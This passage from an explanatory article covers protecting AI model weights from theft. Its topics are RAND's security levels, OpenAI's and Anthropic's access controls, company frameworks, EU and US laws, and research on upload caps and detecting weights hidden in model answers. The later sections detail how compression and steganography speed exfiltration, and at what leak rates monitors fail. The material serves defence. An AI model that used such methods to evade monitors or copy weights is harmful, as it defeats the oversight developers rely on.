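Insiders are hard to place in this scheme. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal syndicate, but already has access that the syndicate would have to work to get. Nevo and colleagues put them in the same class because defending against each costs about the same, though the defences only partly overlap.

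For every route and class, the study estimates how likely one operation is to succeed, on a scale from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (over 80%). RAND's press release on the study (2024) gives the example of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine learning software. An amateur has less than a 20% chance of succeeding, and the most capable state has more than 80%.

RAND estimates that even an amateur has a 40 to 60% chance of tricking staff into helping. Bribery has a less than 20% chance of working for a lone hacker, but a 60 to 80% chance for OC3. A standard state operation has a 20 to 40% chance of getting into an air-gapped network, and a top-priority one has a 60 to 80% chance. Even OC5 has only a 20 to 40% chance of seizing a data centre by military force, partly because the estimates take into account whether an attacker would accept the cost and risk.

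Each figure is the chance that an attack on an average technology company with only basic protection brings the thief closer to the weights, not the chance of stealing them. If a theft needed three separate steps, each with an 80% chance, it would succeed about half the time. Repeated attempts help the attacker, since ten independent tries at 20% each give a nearly 90% chance of at least one success.

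### How far the estimates can be trusted

The numbers are based on expert judgement. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies and six who worked in national security for governments. The experts first gave estimates, then commented on draft scores, and finally argued about them in workshops. Most commented on only a minority of the routes, and the team encouraged them to focus on scores they thought were wrong. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are what the study calls a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average.

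This method is good at catching obvious errors. If an expert called a route impossible for some class of attacker and the team knew that such attackers had used it, the team disregarded the claim. But past cases only show that a route has worked somewhere. Nobody knows how many attempts failed, so the cases can't be used to distinguish a 30% chance of success from a 70% chance. Seeing draft scores may also have pulled people's answers towards the draft.

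The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about spies, break-ins and the most capable states, where most of the relevant experience is secret. Their opinions on model extraction ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. The study warns that its scores may be too low for advanced attackers, because it relies on attacks that somebody discovered.

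It also marked all five AI-specific routes as liable to change very quickly. Distillation, for example, scored 20 to 40% for criminal groups and for standard state operations. Two years later, Anthropic accused ordinary companies of attempting it on a large scale. That doesn't prove the score wrong, but it would have given a developer that planned its defences around the 2024 estimate reason to revise them.

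The number of attack routes open only to states is about a dozen in the study's summary, eight in its main text and nine by a count of its published scores. The scores are best read as a rough ranking of which attackers can do what. They show convincingly that tricking an employee takes far fewer resources than defeating secure hardware, but they can't be used to calculate the risk to a particular company.

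### From SL1 to SL5

The scores nevertheless determine much of what each security level requires. A defence against a route is generally first required at the lowest level whose attackers have more than a 20% chance of using that route. For example, side-channel attacks, which read secrets from a machine's electrical emissions, sounds or timing, score 1 up to OC3 and 2 for OC4, so shielding against them first appears at SL4. A slightly different score could therefore move a measure up or down a level and greatly change its cost. RAND later adjusted the lists of required measures in further rounds of discussion with the experts.

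A company at SL1 follows ordinary good practice. It rents space in a cloud provider's data centre, updates its software fairly often, requires a second login check and restricts access to sensitive files. Nevo and colleagues consider this reliable against only the most trivial attackers.

A company at SL2 does the basics of security thoroughly. It keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, tracks the copies on its network, requires physical security keys for sensitive actions and has outsiders review its defences. SL2 doesn't cover threats from insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks at this level.

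SL3 assumes the attacker already has unexpected access or abilities. Staff who need the weights can use them only through a narrow software interface that makes copying difficult, and sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company runs an insider threat programme, sets out decoys and limits how many queries each account can make. It also pays an elite outside team to attack it, and gives that team its designs and code.

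At SL4, the company no longer relies on software alone for its most critical protections. Hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Where available, confidential computing shields the weights from the rest of the machine while they are in use. Staff may not bring their own devices near the equipment. The company vets its investors and repeatedly tests its security by trying to steal its own weights. According to the study, these measures slow research noticeably and require much larger sacrifices of productivity and convenience than SL3.

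SL5 requires all weights not serving customers to be kept on a network with no outside connection. Nobody may enter the room unsupervised, and a lost key cannot be recovered. The model takes the same time over every answer so that response times reveal nothing. Engineers are not allowed to plug in an outside device to fix a fault, even if customers have to wait.

Higher levels also require more independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The extra layers guard against zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. An attacker with two zero-days may get stuck at the third layer, but a state may have fifty. The layers have to be independent because otherwise a single flaw could open several at once.

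Nevo and colleagues write that a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop the attackers it was built for. For SL5, they say only that someone "could plausibly" claim it stops most of those attackers. In 2024 they thought SL5 was not yet achievable, and that developing the missing technology might take around five years and require help from national security agencies. RAND's detailed SL3 controls and a draft SL5 standard, both from 2026, continued this work.

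Some of the experts thought that the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impossible. They also disagreed about limits on outgoing data, which some called extremely useful and nearly free and others called ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

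Those disagreements matter to anyone who wants to use the levels in a law or a contract. The study says that its lists are neither a standard nor a compliance regime. It calls judging whether a real company has reached a given level "a challenging and even controversial task".

### What RAND wanted done first

The study named eight urgent priorities for leading AI companies:

- write a security plan that covers the full range of threats to the weights
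- move all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems with restricted access
- reduce the number of people who have access
- make it harder to copy weights out through the interfaces that staff and customers use
- set up insider threat programmes
- build several layers of defence, in case one fails
- hire outside teams that attack as a realistic opponent would
- use confidential computing to protect the weights while the model runs.

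RAND's study considered most of these measures feasible within about a year, with confidential computing the hardest. RAND's press release said that none of them was widely implemented. The study says more cautiously that companies had not yet implemented them comprehensively, which allows for partial implementation. It doesn't publish findings for individual companies, so readers can't check either claim.

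Keeping all copies on a few controlled systems would have prevented the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, but Meta would have had to host the model for its researchers, and Mistral for its customers, instead of giving them copies. Securing the weights this way would not have stopped the intruder at OpenAI from finding the discussions of GPT-4 on Slack.

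## 2024 to 2026: the gates laboratories built, and the duties that followed

In June 2024, the month after RAND published its list of priorities, OpenAI described the environment in which it trains unreleased models. Anthropic gave a similar account in May 2025, when it adopted a stricter security standard. Both companies chose their own controls and which thieves to plan for. Laws in the European Union and California have since come to govern some of these choices, and a New York law will do the same from January 2027.

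### One request for weights at OpenAI

OpenAI runs its research machines in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and uses Kubernetes, a program that spreads jobs across many computers. Employees get their permissions through AccessManager, a service OpenAI built. A researcher who wants to work with the weights of an unreleased model has to ask for access to the storage that holds them.

She starts by searching AccessManager for that storage. Permissions are bundled into roles, and a broad role is convenient because it grants access to many resources at once. To discourage requests for broad roles, OpenAI had GPT-4 suggest a narrower one that covers what she searched for. The model may suggest the wrong role, so people check its choice when she makes the request and again when others approve it.

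AccessManager sends the request to the approvers named in the policy for that storage. For weights, more than one person has to agree. OpenAI doesn't say how many, or how often they refuse. Once they approve, the researcher gets access for a fixed period.

She still has to prove her identity to Azure, which checks her permission again. The storage connects to OpenAI's environment over a private link, so the weights are less exposed to the public internet. A separate service holds the passwords and keys her job needs and gives them only to authorised people and programs. While the job runs, the network blocks all outgoing traffic except to listed destinations. When her time is up, she loses access unless she renews it.

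An attacker could also try to change the rules. OpenAI requires other people to approve such changes and limits who can start the automated process that puts them into effect. Software checks each change against the expected configuration, usually several times a day.

A thief who takes over the researcher's session after the approvers have agreed has her access until it expires. The main obstacles left are the list of permitted destinations and OpenAI's detection systems. The list restricts where data can go but not what it contains, so the thief might still be able to send data out through a listed service that accepts uploads. Caps on the volume of outgoing data address this weakness.

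OpenAI says its own staff and outside specialists attack the environment to test it, and that a leading security consultancy has done so too. It published none of their findings. In 2024 it was still deciding which security standards to follow, and expected to add its own requirements because existing standards didn't cover protecting weights. In 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI raised its requirements for research environments again, at what it called great cost.

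### Anthropic's ASL-3 controls

Anthropic links its security to what its models can do. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which don't match RAND's SL1 to SL5. ASL-2 security should stop most opportunistic attackers, while ASL-3 should leave the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

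A model needs ASL-3 protection if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic activated the standard as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model had this capability, though it had not established that the model did.

Anthropic planned its defences around six stages or routes of attack. A thief might get in through an employee's device, a software supplier, an office or a cloud service, then gain wider access and carry the data out. The company says it introduced more than 100 new controls against these threats, including the physical key, written reason and second person's approval that an employee needs to reach the weights.

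Other controls protect Anthropic's equipment and code. The company buys hardware only from vetted suppliers and scans the outside software its programs depend on. Changes to the most sensitive code must carry a cryptographic signature that identifies their author, and some need extra reviewers. Claude helps review routine changes so engineers don't have to wait as long. About 5.2% of employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just inside the 5 to 10% the policy called for.

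An announced control shouldn't count as a working one. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) published a non-binding list of measures it intended to take, including decoy files made to look like model weights, regular searches of its offices for listening devices, and tools that would let researchers work without direct access to the weights. The 2025 report confirms the use of decoys but mentions neither the searches nor the tools. Because the report doesn't list every control, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic introduced either.

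### The thieves ASL-3 leaves out

The standard specifies which attackers Anthropic is trying to stop.

| Attacker | Within ASL-3? |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal groups, terrorists and corporate spies | Yes |
| State-backed campaigns that use broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| State programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources and new methods of attack | No |
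| Employees who neither have nor can request access to systems that process weights | Yes |
| Employees who have such access or can request it | No |
| Insiders compromised by a state | No |

Anthropic leaves out the strongest outside attackers because it expects tests to confirm that the model would not make them meaningfully more dangerous. That is plausible for the weapons ASL-3 addresses, since a state with its own weapons scientists needs a chatbot's help less. It is less convincing for theft in general, because a state might steal a model for its commercial or military value, and the copy could then spread to people it would make more dangerous.

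The exclusion of insiders was more controversial. The policy expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" until 14 May 2025, when Anthropic extended the exclusion to all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic described the revision as minor, and eight days later it announced that ASL-3 was in force.

The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access rather than skill. It covers a junior engineer who can request an hour's access to a system that processes weights, but classes an expert hacker in the sales department as a basic insider. Critics pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how many employees the exception covered. If most technical staff could request access, it would cover most of the people best placed to steal the weights.

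They also argued that the exclusion weakens protection against outsiders. Hackers often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop a dishonest employee may also fail to stop an outsider with a stolen login. Anthropic's second approver partly addresses this problem but, as at OpenAI, doesn't help if the hacker waits until that person has agreed.

The timing also made critics suspect that Anthropic had lowered its standard because it had failed to meet the old one. The public record doesn't show whether they were right. The company could have complied through temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep, and its critics acknowledged that possibility.

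A further objection concerns Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose data centres run Claude. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the standard covers corporate spies, which should include any at these companies. One possible reply is that anyone at a cloud provider who can reach the weights counts as a sophisticated insider and is therefore excluded. That would make the standard consistent, but it would extend the exception to people whom Anthropic neither hires nor supervises. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including protection against insiders, so the remaining question is how well it can check those controls.

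### What Anthropic requires of itself in 2026

Under the original policy, Anthropic had to pause if a model was about to reach a new capability level and the matching protections weren't ready. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy. Anthropic now argues that some of its old commitments made sense only under certain conditions, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI.

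The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* argues that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace and the careful one loses its influence. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for model weights. For the industry as a whole, it recommends security roughly at RAND's SL4 once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or can automate the work of large research teams. In the second case, it also recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from using a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following these recommendations on its own.

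Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what its rivals do. For example, if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else with a model capable of automating AI research, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. That promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the company's security measures, assess how well they work and explain any notable changes. The first, published in February 2026, includes about a page on notable security controls. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally give each report final approval. Outside review is mandatory when a report on a model that can automate AI research leaves out information a reader would need to judge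 the risk. The trust that helps oversee the company can also demand an outside review.

About once a year, another outside party checks whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the security was good enough. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that the company promises to make a good argument for its decisions, but "They decide what is a good argument."

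Anthropic's separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets more specific targets, which are public goals rather than firm commitments. In the October 2026 version, Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical development work by January 2027 and use AI to search them for signs of theft or sabotage by people or models. It also aims to complete a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027.

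The roadmap also shows how such goals change, since Anthropic disclosed both a missed date and its later progress. In May 2026 it postponed work on an isolated research environment by more than four months, because it considered general hardening more urgent. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October it had largely met the goal. It had built a prototype and was using it to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, though it had not focused on physical security to match. It now plans to put some of the systems that run its models into isolated environments soon.

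### What Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI promise

After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frameworks for managing severe risks from AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded them against 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have scored 54%.

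These grades cover risk management as a whole, and protecting weights is only one part of it. The frameworks themselves are a better guide to what each company promises to do to protect them.

Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework was the most specific of the three. It recommended a RAND security level for each dangerous capability, from SL2 for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks to SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. But these recommendations were for the whole field, much as Anthropic's SL4 recommendation is now.

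In its framework from the same month, Meta promised to limit access to a model with critical risks to a small number of experts. It also promised to protect the model against theft, but only as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable, so it is hard to say what would break that promise. Meta published the weights of many of its models at the time, and it needed to secure those only until release.

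xAI's framework of August 2025 aimed to stop a motivated thief who isn't working for a state. That names an attacker, which Meta's promise does not, but it leaves out the state programmes that Google DeepMind's higher levels address. On paper, xAI's aim resembles Anthropic's ASL-3, without a comparable public account of the controls behind it.

Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used vague phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause. Oversight was also weak. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like a chief risk officer's. Three others mentioned something similar, but Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI did not. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

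The study grades written commitments, which Stelling and colleagues caution may not reflect what a company does. They assessed only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company with a detailed framework could therefore score well even if it secured its servers poorly, and a company with excellent security would score badly if its framework was short.

### How much of this outsiders have tested

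The published evidence for these controls varies in strength. SL4 is a recommendation, and Anthropic's isolated environment is a prototype. OpenAI and Anthropic say they already use multiple approvers, expiring permissions and restrictions on outgoing traffic. Their statements are stronger evidence than a plan, but they come from the companies themselves.

Anthropic offers somewhat more outside evidence than OpenAI. Auditors examined Anthropic's early design for ASL-3 and suggested important improvements, and the company holds several general security certificates. These certificates show that a company has a working security programme, but not how long a skilled attacker would need to reach the weights. In these accounts, neither company claims to meet a particular RAND level or reports how often its testers succeeded.

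*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies' security at roughly SL3, enough to disrupt criminal syndicates and insiders but not states. Anthropic's own description of ASL-3 is more modest about insiders, because it excludes anyone who can get near the weights from the threats covered. The article also recounts a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised people used access Anthropic had given to a contractor to reach its Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release.

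That incident involved the use of a model, not the theft of its weights. No one has reported that the intruders who entered OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal systems later in the year took any weights either. Outsiders got past some of the companies' barriers in these cases, but the cases provide little evidence about the strength of the innermost ones, because nobody has shown that the intruders tried to break them.

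### What the law asks

Three sets of rules now deal with the security of weights, or soon will.

| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk"; the Code binds only companies that sign it | Developers of the largest models with annual revenue above $500 million | Large developers, on similar terms to California's |
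| What it asks about weights | Adequate security for the model and its physical infrastructure; the Code lists measures | A published account of how the company secures unreleased weights, which it must then follow | A published framework that covers security |
| Who checks | The European Commission's AI Office | The state's attorney general; an emergency office receives incident reports | A new office in the financial regulator; the attorney general can sue |

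The EU has the most demanding rules. The AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the provider must then protect the model and the machines that hold it. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is one way to show compliance. A company that signs it must say which attackers it intends to stop, and these must include insiders and outside thieves who don't work for a state.

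The Code lists measures to reach that goal. Signatories should encrypt the weights, keep a register of every place they store them, restrict which people and software can reach them, and vet staff with access. They should also have outsiders test their security. A company may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same purpose. The duty ends when the company publishes the weights, and doesn't apply to models less capable than one that anyone can already download.

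This is stricter on paper than ASL-3, because a signatory can't simply omit insiders with access from its plans. How much stricter depends on what the AI Office accepts as adequate. The office gained its full enforcement powers in August 2026, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on weights. Meta refused to sign. The AI Act still binds Meta, which must show in some other way that its security is adequate.

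California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers who have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply to those with high revenue, who must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or copying by people inside or outside the company. The law sets no minimum level of security and requires no outside audit.

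It does make a company answerable for its own promises. As Stelling and colleagues note, breaking them can cost up to $1 million per violation, although what counts as a violation remains unclear. The vague wording they criticise therefore has legal consequences, because a company that promises "appropriate" security has much more room to argue than one that promises a second approver for every request, where a court could recognise a breach. Anthropic covers such legal duties in separate compliance documents, so a change to its voluntary policy doesn't by itself change what California can enforce.

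New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, so it too relies mainly on frameworks companies write. Companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The rules also differ on whether a company has to report stolen weights. Signatories to the EU's Code have five days to report a serious security breach, including the copying of weights. California requires a report of such a theft only if it leads to death or physical injury. Anthropic (2026) proposed a broader rule in June, in a policy framework for American lawmakers. It would count any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a critical safety incident, whether or not anyone was hurt.

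## 2024 to 2026: limiting how much data can leave

A cap on outgoing data, like the one among Anthropic's ASL-3 controls, works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed such caps in a February 2024 post, *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (exfiltration means moving data out without permission). Rinberg and other researchers later took up the idea. A cap gives less protection when customers need to receive more data or when a thief can compress the weights further.

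### How long a copy takes

A simple formula gives the time a thief needs:

time = weight size in bits ÷ (compression factor × leak rate)

The leak rate is how many bits per second the thief gets out, and it can't exceed the cap. The compression factor is how many times smaller the thief makes the file before sending it.

For example, a model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up 8 × 10¹² bits. A thief with a connection of 1 gigabit per second could copy it in about 2.2 hours. Under a cap of 1 megabit per second, the copy would take about 93 days, or about 23 days if the thief first compressed the file fourfold.

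Those extra days help only if someone is trying to detect the theft. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume a fixed chance *p* of detection each day, so a theft lasting *T* days succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If the daily chance of detection is 1%, the 93-day theft succeeds about 39% of the time, the 23-day theft about 79% of the time, and the two-hour theft almost always.

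### Customers need the same exit

A popular service sends out so much text that any cap on its output has to be high. If it produces a million tokens a second at two bytes each, it sends out as much data as the example weight file holds in under six days. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues put the actual output of inference servers, the machines that run finished models for users, at around a terabyte of tokens a day, which would match the size of the example file every day.

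A thief who controls such a server could hide weights in answers that look normal, since customers would complain if he sent weights in place of answers. This technique is called steganography. For example, when "big" and "large" would fit a sentence equally well, choosing "big" can stand for a 1 and "large" for a 0. An accomplice with ordinary customer accounts then collects the answers and reads off the bits.

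Brown and colleagues modelled this kind of theft for a system roughly like GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each. They assumed the thief controls up to 200,000 accounts and can use up to a tenth of the data in each answer. At those upper limits, the theft would take the following times.

| What each account receives per day | Original file | File compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | About 16 years | About 6 months |
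| The same, plus one image | About 4 months | Under 4 days |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of audio | About 6 days | About 4.5 hours |
| The same, plus 30 minutes of video | Under 4 hours | About 7 minutes |

These times favour the thief because they are based on a network of 200,000 accounts, about ten times as large as the biggest one Anthropic described in its reports on distillation. With a tenth of the accounts, every time in the table would be ten times as long. The one-tenth share comes from research on text, and the team applied it to images, sound and video for simplicity. The model also leaves out the likelihood that a busier thief is easier to catch.

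The table shows that adding audio or video can shorten a theft more than compression does. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the machines that hold the language model from those that send finished media to users. The cap around the language model then only has to allow for text. Greenblatt also suggested compressing the answers, so that a lower cap would be enough to serve the same customers.

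### How small a thief can make the file

Developers compress their models to make them cheaper to run, and can shrink them up to about fourfold with little loss in quality. They can't go much further because the compressed model still has to run efficiently. A thief doesn't need the compressed file to run efficiently, so they can shrink it far more and repair the damage later with some extra training on their own machines.

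Brown and colleagues tested this on two small open models that originally used 16 bits per weight. They compressed the models, retrained them briefly and then gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B (1.5 billion weights) | 16 | None | 56.5% |
| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
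| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| Qwen2-7B (7 billion weights) | 16 | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The smaller model kept almost all of its performance after 14-fold compression and retraining on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the amount its developers had used to train it. The same retraining applied to random weights produced a model that performed no better than chance, so the knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

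The larger model lost much more, though it also got only a twentieth as much retraining. At 3 bits per weight, an existing compression method designed for ordinary service did as well as the team's own.

The paper claims that thieves could compress models 16-fold to 100-fold "with minimal trade-offs". The exam results support only the low end of that range, and only for one small model. The team also suggests that a 160-fold reduction may be possible for Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion weights. They based that estimate on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals, and did not fully test whether the compressed model still worked. Similar measurements led them to suspect that larger models are easier to compress. If so, the danger is greatest for the leading models, which are far larger than any in the study.

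A thief also gains less from compression if the developer has already compressed the file. The trillion-weight model in the example uses 8 bits per weight, so compressing it to 1.15 bits shrinks it sevenfold rather than 14-fold. That would cut the theft from 93 days to about 13, and the developer would have to lower the cap sevenfold to make it take 93 days again.

### Changing the weights to hinder a thief

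The same team tried three defences that alter the weights. In one, it retrained a model to make its weights harder to compress. This would prolong a theft by only 3 to 10%, so a 13-day theft would last at most about a day longer.

Another defence, proposed by Buck Shlegeris in 2023, is to scramble the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. However, the team found that standard matrix methods can undo much of the scrambling, and used them to repair a single layer easily. Relearning the whole model at once was much harder, but the team still concluded that scrambling is not enough on its own.

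They preferred forensic watermarks, small changes to the weights that record when and where a copy was in use. Adding a mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the team could still read it without error after some further training of the model. The team did not test whether a thief who knew about the mark could remove it. Like the watermark in the leaked Mistral model, the mark can help only after a leak.

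### Checking answers against a second run

Another approach keeps the same cap but reduces how much data can be hidden in the answers. A language model scores the possible next tokens, then uses random numbers to pick one. These numbers come from a starting value called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the seed can therefore repeat the run and should get almost exactly the same answer.

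*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check for model weights hidden in the answers sent to customers. The server that sends the answers logs each prompt, answer and seed. A separate, isolated server reruns a random sample of them on a trusted copy of the model and flags tokens that the seed should not have produced, which security staff then investigate. Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the second server can process every position in the finished text at once instead of working token by token.

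Two runs of a model don't always match, even without tampering, because chips round off their calculations and the rounding varies with the order in which they add numbers. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. In the team's experiments, about 2% of tokens could change in this way. The checker has to tolerate such differences, so a thief can still hide data in them.

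The team calculated the most data a thief could hide in an answer by any method, adding up the limits for each token position. If the checker would accept *n* different tokens at a position, the choice among them carries at most log₂(*n*) bits, which is zero for one acceptable token and one bit for two.

The experiments used 500 prompts from real conversations and open models with 3 to 30 billion weights. On the largest model, the check cut the data a thief could hide to under 0.5%, with a false-positive rate below 0.01%. Copying would therefore take more than 200 times as long. In the example of a million tokens a second, it would take more than three years instead of six days. Sevenfold compression would cut this to about five and a half months.

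The checker can inspect a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of those. But the thief must not be able to predict which answers the checker will inspect, or he would hide the data in the others.

The guarantee also requires complete logs, an uncompromised checking server and random numbers that the thief can't influence. A thief who picks the seeds could send a message through them while every token passes the check. Rinberg and colleagues also assume that the thief can't steal the hardware or use side channels such as the timing of answers.

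Some services speed up their models by having a smaller model draft the text. This may require a different check and leave more room for hidden data. The check detects leaks but can't stop them unless the developer holds answers back until they pass, which would slow the service.

### When to raise the alarm

The 2025 work left open how much evidence should trigger an alarm. Even a very low error rate per token produces many false alarms on a busy service. For example, 250 answers of 300 tokens each contain 75,000 tokens, so one error in 10,000 would mean seven or eight false alarms.

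In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested this problem on four open models. Warr, who works at Anthropic, also co-wrote the 2025 paper. Honest runs disagreed on 0.4 to 1.75% of tokens, and 41 to 87% of honest answers contained at least one disagreement. They then tried an alarm that sounds at the first token the 2025 method would class as dangerous. Over 250 answers, it went off for at least 98% of honest streams and missed one of the two kinds of attack entirely. The 2025 paper never recommended such a rule, so this is not quite a failure of its method.

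Their own alarm collects evidence across many answers. It gives more weight to a mismatch when the two leading tokens were far apart, because rounding is then an unlikely explanation. The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1, and after each answer multiplies it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ sets how strongly the score reacts. With *q* at 10% and λ at 2, each suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and each clean one by 0.8. For honest traffic these average out to exactly 1, so the score tends not to grow. If a thief raises the share of suspicious answers to 50%, it passes 200 after about 13 answers.

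The real monitor averages seven such scores and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. The chance that honest traffic ever triggers an alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. This limit holds only while the traffic, model and software remain similar to those the team used for calibration, so a change in what customers ask could require a new calibration.

In every test, the alarm detected a thief who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and honest traffic never set it off. It was much less reliable against a thief who knew the seed and hid data only where two tokens were nearly tied. On one model, it detected this thief at 0.026 bits per token, after about 85 answers. On another, it failed to do so within 250 answers even at 0.030 bits per token, because that model's honest runs already varied more.

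At that rate, a thief who used every answer from a service that generates a million tokens a second would need over eight years to copy the example model, or a little over a year if the model were compressed sevenfold. Monitoring over more than 250 answers might also catch the thief.

### The SL5 draft's physical cap

In March 2026, a task force of security specialists published a first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is written for RAND's highest security level. The standard places the most sensitive weights in weight enclaves, which contain only the systems that need direct access to those weights. Hardware at the edge of each enclave limits how fast data can leave. The limit is meant to hold even if an attacker has taken over the software inside without being noticed.

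The enclaves sit inside a larger network with no connection to the outside world. The draft is mainly for a developer whose models are close to doing AI research by themselves. At that stage, using a model internally may be worth more than selling access to it. Such a developer does not have to fit millions of customers' answers under the cap.

Researchers still need results from the enclave, and the draft suggests ways to keep these small. The developer can remove a model's reasoning before sending its answer out, combine results, or move systems that need a lot of data inside. A powerful model could also write only the plan for an experiment, which less capable models outside would carry out. This approach assumes that the weights are much larger than the output, and the draft requires other controls if they are not. The draft does not say how low the cap should be, which Thiergart and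 colleagues list as an open question.

The cap slows the developer's own transfers as much as a thief's. Each enclave has to be in a single building, with no direct network link to any other enclave. Staff must use encrypted drives to carry anything too large for the cap, including a copy of the model for another site.

This is a particular problem for developers who want to train one model across several data centres, because the sites have to exchange updates repeatedly. A full set of updates for the example model could be as large as the model, and would take 93 days to send at 1 megabit per second. According to the draft, such training may prove infeasible. Its speculative workaround is for staff to move updates between sites on drives once a day, which might work for some forms of training.

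The task force has not decided whether to keep this restriction. It asks for evidence on whether long-distance links could withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row.

How much a cap hinders a machine depends on what the machine does, which may be why RAND's experts disagreed about it. A cap has little effect on a machine that only sends out text, but it may make a machine unusable if that machine has to exchange weights with another building.

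### Theft that a cap doesn't stop

A bandwidth cap limits only data sent over the network. The example model fits on a one-terabyte drive, so an insider who removes a drive or a server can carry the whole file out at once. The SL5 draft's rule is that large transfers go on drives, so the developer has to guard the people who carry them.

A cap also does little against a thief with enough time, and the most capable attackers RAND describes can spend several years on one operation. Making the example model take two years to copy, even with sevenfold compression, would require a cap of about 18 kilobits per second. That is about 1,100 tokens a second, far too little for a large public service. However, a slow thief may end up with an outdated model, and if the developer retrains the model halfway through the theft, the weights copied later may not work with those copied earlier.

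Small secrets get through almost any cap, as they do through Lampson's covert channels. The 2026 alarm missed a leak of 0.030 bits per token. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers of the length in that test. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that such rates could slow the theft of weights without protecting small secrets. If a thief already has an encrypted copy of the weights, for example from a stolen backup drive, the key may be all he needs.

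## 2023 to 2026: keeping weights encrypted while they run

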